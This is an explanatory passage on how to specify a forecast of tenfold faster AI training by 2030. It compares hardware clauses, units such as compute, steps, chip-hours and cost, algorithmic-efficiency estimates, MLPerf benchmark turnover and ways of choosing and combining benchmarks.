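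In MLPerf Training v6.1, published in November 2026, NVIDIA cut the DeepSeek-V3 record from 2.02 to 1.38 minutes. The new run was 1.46 times as fast and used 1.25 times as many chips of the same kind, which leaves a factor of about 1.17 for software and settings. The round no longer included the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, but it added one for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. On that benchmark, NVIDIA trained Qwen3.5 397B to the target in 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin chips, and Google took 18.02 minutes on 640 Ironwood chips.

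These times cover only part of the models' full training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, an older chip. The benchmark run on 1,024 GB300s took 137 chip-hours. Even if one GB300 did the work of ten H800s, the benchmark would cover only about 1/2,000 of the full training.

A full training run lasts for weeks, during which chips fail and teams stop to fix problems. Such interruptions are unlikely in a two-minute benchmark run. The benchmark clock also leaves out up to 20 minutes of model set-up, more than fourteen times as long as the DeepSeek-V3 record. A tenfold speedup on the benchmark might therefore save much less than nine-tenths of the time in practice.

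### The case for fixed hardware

MLPerf's records mix all four ratios, so they are a poor guide to whether training methods have improved. Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf to answer that question. They complain that papers on new training methods often make vague claims such as "frequently delivers faster convergence", and that the people who propose a method usually also choose and tune the methods it is compared with. More than a hundred methods existed when they wrote, but hardly anyone used most of them.

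AlgoPerf runs every entry on the same machine, which fixes the number of chips and their peak speed. Any remaining speedup has to come from lower compute or higher utilisation, and because entries can't change the model or its underlying software, most of the difference comes from the training method. AlgoPerf still measures time rather than steps because the time per step varies between methods, so a method that halves the number of steps but doubles the time per step is no faster.

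The design assumes that the model and the training method can be cleanly separated, which Dahl and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback. Researchers often develop the two together, so a method that works best with a particular model may look worse than it is.

Wall-clock time also depends on how well the code is written, even on a fixed machine. Muon, the method that updates whole matrices at once, requires a slow calculation for each matrix. In the simple version, every chip repeats every calculation. The PyTorch entry divided the matrices among the chips and used numbers with fewer bits. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports that, with the same settings, the improved version scored 0.42 and the simple one 0.38, on a scale where 1 means fastest on every workload. The gain was large on translation and click prediction, where the matrices are large relative to the rest of the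 work, and negligible on language modelling.

Someone who saw only the simple version might have underestimated Muon. The choice of framework matters too, since Schedule-Free AdamW reached its targets on different sets of workloads in PyTorch and JAX. The organisers attributed this to differences in running time.

### When the fixed machine changes

Benchmarks that fix the hardware still change it from time to time. AlgoPerf began with eight V100 chips, each with 16 GB of memory, and its 2026 leaderboard uses four A100s with 40 GB each. The time limit for ResNet-50 fell from 63,008 seconds to 49,918, a factor of 1.26.

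The organisers changed the limits partly in response to the results of the first competition, and they also changed how the JAX code divides work between chips. Times from the old and new machines therefore can't be compared directly, and the figure of 1.26 doesn't measure the new machine's speed advantage.

A forecaster can get around this in two ways. The simpler is to rerun the old method on the new machine, as AlgoPerf did with the baseline and the winning self-tuning entry from its first competition. Both methods are then timed on the same chips, so the old times aren't needed.

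Alternatively, the forecaster can convert the times by running one reference method on both machines and dividing the old machine's time by the new machine's. If the reference takes 10 hours on the old machine and 5 on the new, the conversion factor is 2, and a 20-hour run on the new machine counts as 40 hours on the old.

The hardware factor depends on the benchmark. Rubin's advantage over GB300 ranged from 1.4 to 2, so the same 20-hour run could count as anything from 28 to 40 hours. Against a 240-hour baseline, the speedup would be between 6 and 8.6 times. The panel would need to measure a separate hardware factor for each of its ten benchmarks.

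A chip's specifications are a poor substitute for measuring how fast it trains a model. An A100 is rated about 2.5 times as fast as a V100 in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 1.2 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and most training runs mix the two. Chips with similar names can also differ in speed. KRAI, a benchmarking company, found that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30–35% longer on NVIDIA's GH200 than on the same number of H200s. The GH200s were drawing about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, which KRAI thinks explains most of the gap. A clause that allows only "the same chips as in 2025" should therefore specify the whole machine, including its power limit.

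Time limits need the same care as measured times. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, used a version of AlgoPerf's procedure to test VeLO, a training method that is itself a neural network. In this procedure, researchers set a time limit for each workload, run every method for the full limit several times, and take each method's median score at 75% of the limit. The best median becomes the target. Since the target comes from runs under the same limit, researchers with a different machine can repeat the procedure without using times measured on someone else's.

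The time limit can still affect how a method behaves. VeLO requires the number of training steps in advance and trains more aggressively when that number is smaller. Rezk and colleagues gave it the number of steps that would fit into either the full time limit or three-quarters of it. With the smaller number, VeLO reached the ImageNet validation target in 58,713 seconds instead of 62,587, but on a molecule-property workload, the smaller number made it miss the training target. A careless conversion of the time limit into steps could therefore change the result.

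### Three hardware clauses for the example forecast

The panel could allow any hardware, require the 2025 hardware, or set a budget. In the previous section's invented ImageNet case, the target was 90% accuracy. The 2025 run reached it in 60 hours on 64 chips, and the 2030 run reached it in 10 hours on 640 chips.

| Clause | Question it answers | Speedup factor in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
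| Any hardware | How soon can anyone get this result? | 6 |
| The 2025 hardware | How much have training methods and software improved? | between about 0.6 and 1 |
| The 2025 budget | How much sooner can someone with the same money get it? | 6, if chip-hours have become at least 40% cheaper |

The fixed-hardware result is a range because we don't know how well the 2030 run scaled, and we would need a run on 64 chips to find out. If it scaled perfectly, 64 chips would take 100 hours, so the 2030 method would be slower than the 2025 one. But if the tenfold increase in chips brought only a 5.8-fold speedup, as it did for NVIDIA on DeepSeek-V3, 64 chips would take 58 hours and the two methods would be about equal.

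A cap on total cost restricts the size of the cluster less than it seems to. If the work divides evenly, ten times as many chips finish in a tenth of the time and the rental bill stays the same, so the cap limits only the chip-hours that a larger cluster wastes. In the invented case, the 2030 run used 6,400 chip-hours and the 2025 run used 3,840, so the 2030 run would stay within the budget only if the price of a chip-hour had fallen by at least 40%. A panel that wants to limit the size of the cluster should cap the cluster's hourly cost instead.

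The any-hardware clause best fits the example forecast, which is about what a public system will be able to do, not why. It is also the easiest to check, because MLPerf already publishes suitable times, whereas testing the fixed-hardware version would require somebody to keep a 2025 machine running until 2030. However, money alone may buy a tenfold speedup. Assuming the same 5.8-fold gain, the 2025 team could have reached 90% in about 10 hours by renting 640 chips. The 2030 run would then have been no faster, so the baseline must also allow any hardware.

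With that condition, the panel can add a hardware clause:

Both the baseline system and the later one may use any number of chips of any kind that customers could buy or rent at the time. Each result must include the number and type of chips. If anyone has run the 2025 method on the later system, the panel publishes that time alongside the speedup factor but doesn't use it to decide the outcome.

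## Compute, steps and money as other measures

The hardware clause allows any number of chips, so a team with enough money can buy part of the speedup. A panel that dislikes this could instead compare the two runs by their arithmetic operations, training steps, chip-hours, cost or electricity use. The factor would still be the baseline amount divided by the later one, but its value could be very different.

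### What each unit counts and misses

Compute to target is the number of operations a run performs before it reaches the target. It doesn't depend on the number or speed of the chips, so it is useful for comparing methods many years apart. But researchers usually calculate it from the model's design, which ignores the time chips spend fetching numbers from memory or waiting for each other. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sparse models, which skip much of their arithmetic, for instance because many of their parameters are zero. Sparsity can reduce the theoretical count by several orders of magnitude while improving speed far less.

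A team can also report a misleadingly low operation count. Some researchers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and others as one, so comparing counts that use different conventions can create or hide a twofold difference. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can lower the reported count even more if the team counts only the small model's training.

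Training steps are easy to count, since each step is one update of the parameters, but steps vary in size. Quadrupling the batch size puts four times as many examples into each step. Some methods also look several updates ahead before making one, and Dehghani and colleagues warn that these methods can stretch the step count arbitrarily.

Chip-hours count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so switching to faster chips reduces them. The original GPT-2 run used 5,376 chip-hours and Karpathy's 2026 run used about 24, a 221-fold reduction. This is four times the wall-clock speedup because the later run also used a quarter as many chips. Chip-hours also don't measure how long a run takes, since one chip running for 1,000 hours counts the same as 1,000 chips running for one hour.

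Most organisations ultimately care about dollars, but the price of a chip-hour can change for reasons unrelated to training. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that H100 rental prices fell early in 2026 to about 23% below their January level. By the autumn they were more than a third above the January level, according to both that article and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The same run on the same machine would therefore have cost at least 1.7 times as much in the autumn as at the earlier low. Teams can also choose which price to quote, such as a temporary discount or the cost of running chips they already own.

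Energy is power multiplied by time, so it can fall even when a run takes longer. In KRAI's fine-tuning test, the GH200 chips took about a third longer than the H200s but drew 27% less power, so they used slightly less energy. A team that wants a low energy figure can cap its chips' power and wait longer, or measure only the chips and leave out the cooling.

### The fall in compute since AlexNet

The best-known estimate of progress measured in compute comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which Erdil and Besiroglu criticised. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet, the model that set off the current interest in neural networks, at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

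Each model's training compute was the number of operations per training image, multiplied by the number of images in an epoch and the number of epochs the model took to reach the target. A software library counted the operations. Most of the models were existing open-source versions, trained with their suggested settings and very little tuning.

| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total saving |
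|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, while EfficientNet-b0 matched its accuracy in four, with about half as many operations per epoch. GoogLeNet used more operations per epoch than AlexNet, but it needed so few epochs that it still used fewer operations in total.

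The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law in its original form would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. If the compute needed kept halving every 16 months, it would fall about 13-fold in five years, so the example forecast would come true if it were about compute.

The figure of 44 depends on some seemingly minor choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its creators had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each stage of training. With the original schedule, many of the newer models reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the rate dropped sharply. The smoother schedule often increased the measured saving two- to fourfold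 but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown still thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress. It leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible, and earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to reach it. On the other hand, it covers only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used in the automated search through many designs that produced EfficientNet.

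Progress in translation was faster. They estimated that the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, needed 61 times less compute than a model called Seq2Seq from three years earlier to translate English into French equally well. Seq2Seq had used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Transformer's full run used 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and it drew level about 20% of the way through:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

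That implies a halving every six months. The Transformer also matched GNMT, a system only one year older, with a ninth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown based these figures on published compute estimates and information from the Transformer's creators rather than retraining the models, so the translation results are rougher than the ImageNet ones.

Their paper also shows how much reductions in compute and cost can differ. Reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50 took 10 times less compute in 2019 than it had four years earlier. For nearly the same target, the cost of the cheapest DAWNBench entry fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation, which a count of operations does not measure, all contributed to the fall in cost.

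### Newer estimates for language models

AlexNet's accuracy is now far too easy a target to reveal much about current methods, and most newer benchmarks last only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

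score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α sets how steeply the score rises as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can be used to compare two models that have no benchmarks in common.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

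C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute while keeping the same methods and data, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and a tenfold reduction takes about 15 months.

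The estimates from the three families range from no saving to 50-fold a year, mainly because k is hard to estimate. Llama 3.1 alone implies about 20-fold, compared with four- or fivefold for the older families, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they estimated k from every model with a known amount of training compute, the yearly saving fell to 2.7-fold. That estimate uses more data but probably understates progress, because some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute. They also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found savings of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

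Their method also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found strong evidence against this. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which took larger runs.

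An earlier estimate put the total saving in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold saving at small scale. They could account for 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's large models, but only by extrapolating far beyond their experiments, and most of that saving came from the switch to Transformers. A panel whose benchmarks take a few hours on a few chips should therefore expect slower progress than estimates from the largest models suggest.

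Forecasters also can't simply multiply the savings reported in separate papers to get the total. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from the individual changes they had tested, they got 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

### What happens when AlgoPerf counts steps

AlgoPerf's organisers tested how much the unit matters by ranking the same 13 entries twice. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, they replaced each entry's time-to-target with the median number of steps it took and left the rest of the scoring alone. Some of the results were:

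| Entry | Score by time | Score by steps | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 0.525 | 1st, unchanged |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 0.395 | 5th to 6th |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 0.422 | 6th to 5th |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 0.310 | 10th to 9th |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 0.246 | 0.264 | 12th to 11th |
| Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 0.130 | 0.167 | 13th, unchanged |

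Counting steps instead of time mostly favors methods with slow steps, because it leaves out the extra work in each step. DiLoCo takes a series of ordinary steps and then makes a larger correction based on where they led. On click prediction, DiLoCo's steps took 2.2 times as long as the baseline method's, and those of the JAX version of Muon took almost twice as long.

No entry moved by more than one place, and the top four kept their order. This result probably understates how much the unit matters, because an entry that ran out of time still counted as a failure in the step ranking, even if it might have reached the target in few steps.

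The differences are clearer on single workloads. On language modelling, the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 needed 68,640 steps and the baseline method needed 47,039, a speedup factor of 0.69 when measured in steps. But Schedule-Free's steps took about half as long, so it reached the target in 32% of the time limit, compared with 43% for the baseline, a speedup factor of 1.3 when measured in time. Differences in batch size may explain part of the difference in step time, since a step with fewer examples is usually quicker.

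The organisers also changed one thing at a time to find out why the PyTorch version of Muon scored higher than the JAX one, 0.423 against 0.285. Moving the simple code to PyTorch added 0.012, and dividing the matrices among the chips added 0.017. Adopting the PyTorch entry's settings, such as its learning rate, added 0.109, nearly four-fifths of the difference.

Better code helped more once the settings were good. With the new settings, the improved code's lead over the simple version, given in the previous section, was more than twice the gain from dividing the matrices under the old ones. Faster steps had allowed well-tuned runs to finish within the time limit. A pure step count does not measure that kind of improvement.

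### One invented case in six units

Suppose a 2025 team reaches its target in 100 hours on 50 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 45% of that speed, so the run uses 8.1 × 10²¹ operations of compute.

A 2030 team has a method that needs a third as many training examples, and therefore a third of the compute. It uses 200 chips of the same kind and makes the batch four times as large to keep them in use. The chips spend more time exchanging results, so utilisation drops to 30% and each chip draws 600 watts instead of 700. The rent has risen from $2 to $5 per chip-hour. The previous section's formula gives a training time of 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours.

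| Unit | 2025 run | 2030 run | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 90,000 | 7,500 | 12 |
| Wall-clock time | 100 hours | 12.5 hours | 8 |
| Compute | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 |
| Energy used by the chips | 3,500 kWh | 1,500 kWh | 2.3 |
| Chip-hours | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 |
| Cost | $10,000 | $12,500 | 0.8 |

A forecast of a tenfold improvement is correct only if the improvement is measured in training steps. Training became eight times faster but cost a quarter more.

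The factor for steps is so large because the new method used a larger batch. With the original batch size, it would have needed 30,000 steps and the factor would have been 3, the same as for compute. The wall-clock factor would also have been 3 if the team had kept to 50 chips at 45% utilisation. The gains beyond that factor in steps and wall-clock time came from using more chips and giving them more examples at once.

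The invented rent rises by 150%, which is large but realistic. iXBT's article puts the increase for NVIDIA's H200 at 143% between January and October 2026, and Asianet Newsable gives an earlier figure of 160%. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius began charging $5.40 per H200-hour that October. If the rent had stayed at $2, the 2030 run would have cost $5,000 and the factor would have been 2.

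### Why the largest runs need not get shorter

All these comparisons hold the target fixed, but companies training the most capable models rarely do. When training becomes more efficient, they can keep the same schedule and train a better model. The largest runs could therefore take as long as before, or longer, even with a tenfold speedup on fixed benchmarks.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long such a run should last. They imagined a team with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means better chips for the same money but less time to use them. If the computing speed that a dollar buys is H at the start, and the run lasts L years, the total compute per dollar is H × L. When H grows at a continuous rate g per year, delaying the start a little raises H by a proportion g and cuts L by a proportion 1 ÷ L. The two effects balance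 when:

L = 1 ÷ g

They estimated g, the annual growth rate, at 0.281 for hardware, which makes the best length for a training run 3.6 years. Adding Hernandez and Brown's rate for better methods, 0.541, shortens it to 1.2 years, and adding the growth in training budgets shortens it to 6.5 months.

The formula doesn't include the level of efficiency, so if methods become ten times as efficient and then keep improving at the same rate as before, the best length doesn't change. It falls only if progress speeds up. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the original analysis, used more recent rates of threefold a year for methods and 1.35-fold for hardware, and put the limit at 8.6 months. If methods improved sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, the same formula would give 5.7 months.

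Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, even as the compute needed for a given result fell. On that trend, training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* extends the same reasoning to money, arguing that more efficient methods lead companies to spend more on compute.

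The formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a description of how companies plan. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written for a 2023 mentorship programme involving Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested it against past training runs. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old, which is older than one would expect if teams timed their runs to get the best hardware. The longest run lasted six months, which exceeded the tightest of the model's four limits (5.4 months) but not the other three. Renting weakens the model further, because teams that rent can wait until just before a deadline and then use many chips at once.

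### Which unit suits which forecast

The best argument for wall-clock time is that it includes everything that delays a result, such as slow memory, idle chips and computationally heavy steps, whether or not anyone thought to count them. It is also what researchers care about when they are waiting for an experiment, and an observer can check it without knowing how the model works. Its weakness is that more spending or better programming can shorten it without any improvement in the training method.

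Compute is the better unit for tracking methods over a long period. Researchers can often estimate it years later from a published description, even if the original machine no longer exists, and a team can't reduce it just by renting more chips. Hernandez and Brown point out that gains in methods and hardware multiply, so a forecaster can predict each separately and combine them. But to convert the combined figure into a training time, the forecaster also has to predict the number of chips and their utilisation. The saving may also depend on the size of the run.

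A forecast about progress in training methods should use compute and state the scale of the runs. Steps are a reasonable substitute only when the model and batch size stay the same and the steps involve similar work. Chip-hours are useful mainly for comparing runs on the same chip. A forecast about who will be able to afford training should use dollars and specify whether to use actual prices or one fixed price list. Energy suits a forecast about electricity demand if the measurement covers the whole machine and its cooling.

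The example forecast is about how quickly a public system can deliver a given result, so it should still be measured in hours. The hardware clause already requires each team to report its chips, so readers can calculate chip-hours. The panel should also ask each team how much compute it used to reach the target and how it counted that compute, to show how much of a tenfold speedup came from needing less arithmetic.

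## Which benchmarks, and who chooses them

The example forecast now has a target, a way to measure time and a hardware rule, but it doesn't describe the panel that will choose the ten benchmarks. That choice alone can decide whether the forecast comes true, because training speeds up much more on some tasks than on others.

### Why the list has to come first

Suppose that 30 image and language benchmarks would have been reasonable choices in 2025, and that by 2030 training is ten times faster on six of them. If the panel draws ten of the 30 at random in 2025, it has less than a 1% chance of getting the five or more of those six that the forecast needs to come true. If it chooses in 2030 instead, it can include all six and make the forecast true. The panel could do this without being dishonest, because the tasks with the most progress are often the ones that everyone is working on.

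An agreed list of benchmarks also gives people with opposing views a common test. Dahl and colleagues recall that researchers spent years publishing papers to persuade computer-vision specialists that neural networks were better, but the specialists were convinced only after neural networks did well in high-profile competitions such as the ImageNet challenge.

The drawback of a fixed list is that it becomes outdated as training gets faster. One of MLPerf's language benchmarks used BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. By June 2025, NVIDIA could train it to the benchmark's target in 0.3 minutes, so a run ten times faster would have taken under two seconds. On six of that round's seven benchmarks, a tenfold speedup over NVIDIA's best run would have brought the time below ten seconds. At that point the result depends more on how quickly a cluster can start and stop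 than on how quickly it trains.

A published list also gives companies years to write code that speeds up those ten benchmarks and little else. AlgoPerf discourages this by restricting methods that work for only one kind of model or data, and by scoring each entry jointly across all of AlgoPerf's workloads.

### What experts are good at, and where they go wrong

Experts can help choose the benchmarks because they know things that an outsider would probably miss, such as whether two tasks make the same demands on a machine. Mattson and colleagues describe how MLPerf's founders picked the first seven benchmarks. The founders wanted tasks from several fields that mattered to business and research, asked the tens of companies and universities supporting the project what was relevant, and kept the list short so that entrants could afford to run it.

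Benchmarks chosen for relevance are usually chosen for their relevance at the time. When MLPerf replaced its GPT-3 benchmark with Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons (2025) said the new model represented the current state of the art. A year later, MLCommons added two mixture-of-experts models because all the major generative models of the previous two years had used that kind of sparse design. These are good reasons for choosing a benchmark to help people buy machines this year, but weaker ones for choosing a benchmark for a five-year forecast.

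A little evidence suggests that benchmarks' popularity is predictable over shorter periods. Tamay (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which benchmark would lead in 2022 (*Which image classification benchmark will be most popular*). The site recorded answers as numbers. The 31 forecasters' final combined forecast was 1.02, and the correct answer was option 1. But this was one question, and forecasters could update their answers until the day before 2022 began.

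Choosing popular benchmarks can also bias the forecast towards success. In the June 2025 round, MLCommons found that eight-chip systems trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 2.28 times as fast as six months earlier. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B was 2.10 times as fast, while the older benchmarks improved less. On 64 chips, Stable Diffusion had become 3.68 times faster since the last comparable round, but RetinaNet, an older model that finds objects in photographs, only 1.43 times faster. MLCommons concludes that the industry is focusing on newer tasks. New benchmarks may also have more easy speedups left, because nobody has spent years tuning for them.

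Experts may also have a stake in which benchmarks are chosen. AMD, which sells AI chips, led the development of the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark that replaced BERT, and entered its own chips in the first round that used it. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks employees of NVIDIA, AMD, Dell and Krai for creating new benchmarks for a related suite, which measures how fast trained models run. This isn't evidence of cheating. The companies that build these systems know them best, and rivals work on the same suites. But a company could argue in good faith for a model that happens to fit its own chips' memory.

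Experts can also disagree about which benchmarks belong on the list, even when the panel has limited it to image recognition and language processing. MLPerf filed speech recognition under "language" and image generation under "marketing, art, gaming". Another panel could reasonably leave speech out or count image generation as an image task, and either decision might change whether the claim is judged true.

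### How MLPerf's suite has changed

MLPerf is the best available evidence of how long benchmarks chosen by experts stay in use, because a panel of experts has been revising its list since 2018. None of the first seven benchmarks is still on the list. The table shows the changes since the last round that included ResNet-50.

| Round | Benchmarks that left | Benchmarks that joined |
|---|---|---|
| v4.1, November 2024 | ResNet-50 (image classification), 3D U-Net (medical images) | no replacement |
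| v5.0, June 2025 | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| v5.1, November 2025 | BERT, Stable Diffusion v2 | Llama 3.1 8B, FLUX.1 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | RetinaNet (object detection), R-GAT (graphs) | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 20B |
| v6.1, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning), DLRMv4 (recommendations) |

MLCommons' pages give different last rounds for ResNet-50 in MLPerf Training. *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, from around the time of v4.1, lists v4.0 as the latest round with ResNet-50, while a later MLCommons page lists v4.1. The last round was probably v4.0, in June 2024, because NVIDIA's table of every v4.1 benchmark doesn't include image classification.

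BERT last appeared in MLPerf Training v5.0, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) names Llama 3.1 8B as its replacement. The new benchmark received 15% more entries than BERT had. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, saw the growing number of entries for generative models as a sign that the field was focusing on them "to some extent at the expense of other potential applications".

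Only one of the seven benchmarks from June 2025, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, was still in the suite 17 months later. NVIDIA's list for v6.1 contains five language models, one image generator and one recommendation system, but no image recognition benchmark.

The skills tested by the language benchmarks have also changed. In 2018 the benchmarks were two translation tasks, scored with BLEU. For DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons (2026) sets a target loss of 3.6 on held-out text, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. Forecasts about "language processing" made in 2018 and 2026 would therefore be about rather different skills.

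### What this does to an old forecast

If a panel had adopted all five of MLPerf's image and translation benchmarks in 2018 for a forecast ending in 2026, none would have lasted to the end. MLCommons dropped both translation tasks after v0.7 (the third round), the lighter object-detection task after v1.1, the heavier one after v3.1, and ResNet-50 after v4.0.

The targets also changed between rounds. The lighter object-detection target rose from 21.2 to 23.0 on a scale of 100, in addition to the increases for ImageNet and one translation task described earlier. Only two of the five benchmarks kept the same target from their first round to their last.

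The panel would be left with old records, some set against the wrong target. Someone could surely train ResNet-50 faster on a 2026 cluster than anyone did in 2024, but MLPerf has no entry for it. AlgoPerf still times ImageNet training, but on a fixed machine, so its results don't measure how fast the largest clusters can train. A forecast that relied only on official results would tend to fail because companies had lost interest in the benchmarks, whether or not training had become faster.

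Letting the list follow MLPerf wouldn't solve this, since nobody had trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2018. The panel could link old and new benchmarks the way statisticians link price indices when products change. If BERT training became four times faster before MLPerf dropped it, and Llama 3.1 8B training then became three times faster, the linked speedup would be 12. But if new benchmarks usually improve fastest at first, as the June 2025 results suggest, the linked speedup would include each benchmark's quick early gains and omit the slower years that follow. It could easily reach ten without training on any single task becoming ten times faster.

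If a forecast is about matching an earlier year's results, the panel should keep the original benchmarks. It should store the data, the reference code and the scoring program in 2025, before any of them disappear, so that people can still run the benchmarks later.

### Lotteries, sealed tasks and altered workloads

Naming the suite early prevents anyone from choosing the benchmarks with the best results afterwards, but the experts can still favour their own products. A lottery would make that harder. The experts could agree on a pool of 30 suitable benchmarks and draw ten at random, so anyone who wanted to bias the result would have to influence the whole pool.

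Special tuning is harder to prevent. The panel could seal a few extra benchmarks in 2025 and open them at the deadline, so nobody could prepare for them. That works when entrants hand in code that the organisers can run on a new task. But the example forecast counts times that companies publish for their own systems, and no company can publish a time for a task it doesn't know about.

AlgoPerf's organisers have the entrants' code, so they can run it on altered workloads. Dahl and colleagues made 24 variants, three for each of the eight main workloads, to imitate the changes researchers ordinarily make to their models. The organisers can then check whether a training method still works on a slightly different model. The variants also showed that researchers need better ways to carry settings over from one workload to another.

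Altered workloads suit a forecast about training methods better than one about the fastest public system. The example forecast is about the fastest public system, so a system that trains only one model extremely quickly still counts. The panel could run a few altered workloads to check how narrow the gains are and publish the results without counting them toward the forecast.

### Letting a future panel judge

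Another approach is to name no benchmarks and let experts decide later whether two models perform equally well. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in a 2025 pilot survey about the pace of AI progress. METR reports that the participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

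The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster. To make this precise, the organisers measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. It measures how much more compute the earlier methods would have needed to match the later model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute and its methods halved the compute needed, effective compute grew fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

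This definition requires knowing when two models have "the same performance", and METR doubted that any single benchmark could show this for models of very different ability. Earlier researchers had often compared how well models predict text, but this measure misses improvements made after the main training, such as those behind reasoning models. The survey therefore referred to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

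| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition in the second row brought the two groups' forecasts much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant also suspected that developers would train for RE-Bench's small, unchanging set of tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

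The experts and superforecasters agreed on speed but not on its consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use in one year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained.

METR treats these results as only suggestive. The sample was small, the experts weren't representative of the field, and on several questions participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Judging by their written reasons, some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently.

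That last problem is the main drawback of a hypothetical panel. The standard can't go out of date, but forecasters have to predict both the technology and the opinions of experts nobody has appointed. METR had little choice, because it wanted to compare models with widely different abilities. A training-speed forecast holds the task and the target fixed, so it doesn't need a panel's judgement.

### Turning ten speedups into one verdict

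Once the panel has a speedup factor for each benchmark, it needs a rule for combining them. If training became 2, 3, 4, 10 and 100 times faster on five benchmarks, the choice of rule determines whether the overall result counts as a tenfold speedup.

| Rule | Result | Tenfold? |
|---|---|---|
| Every benchmark must reach 10 | the lowest factor is 2 | no |
| At least half must reach 10 | two of five do | no |
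| Median | 4 | no |
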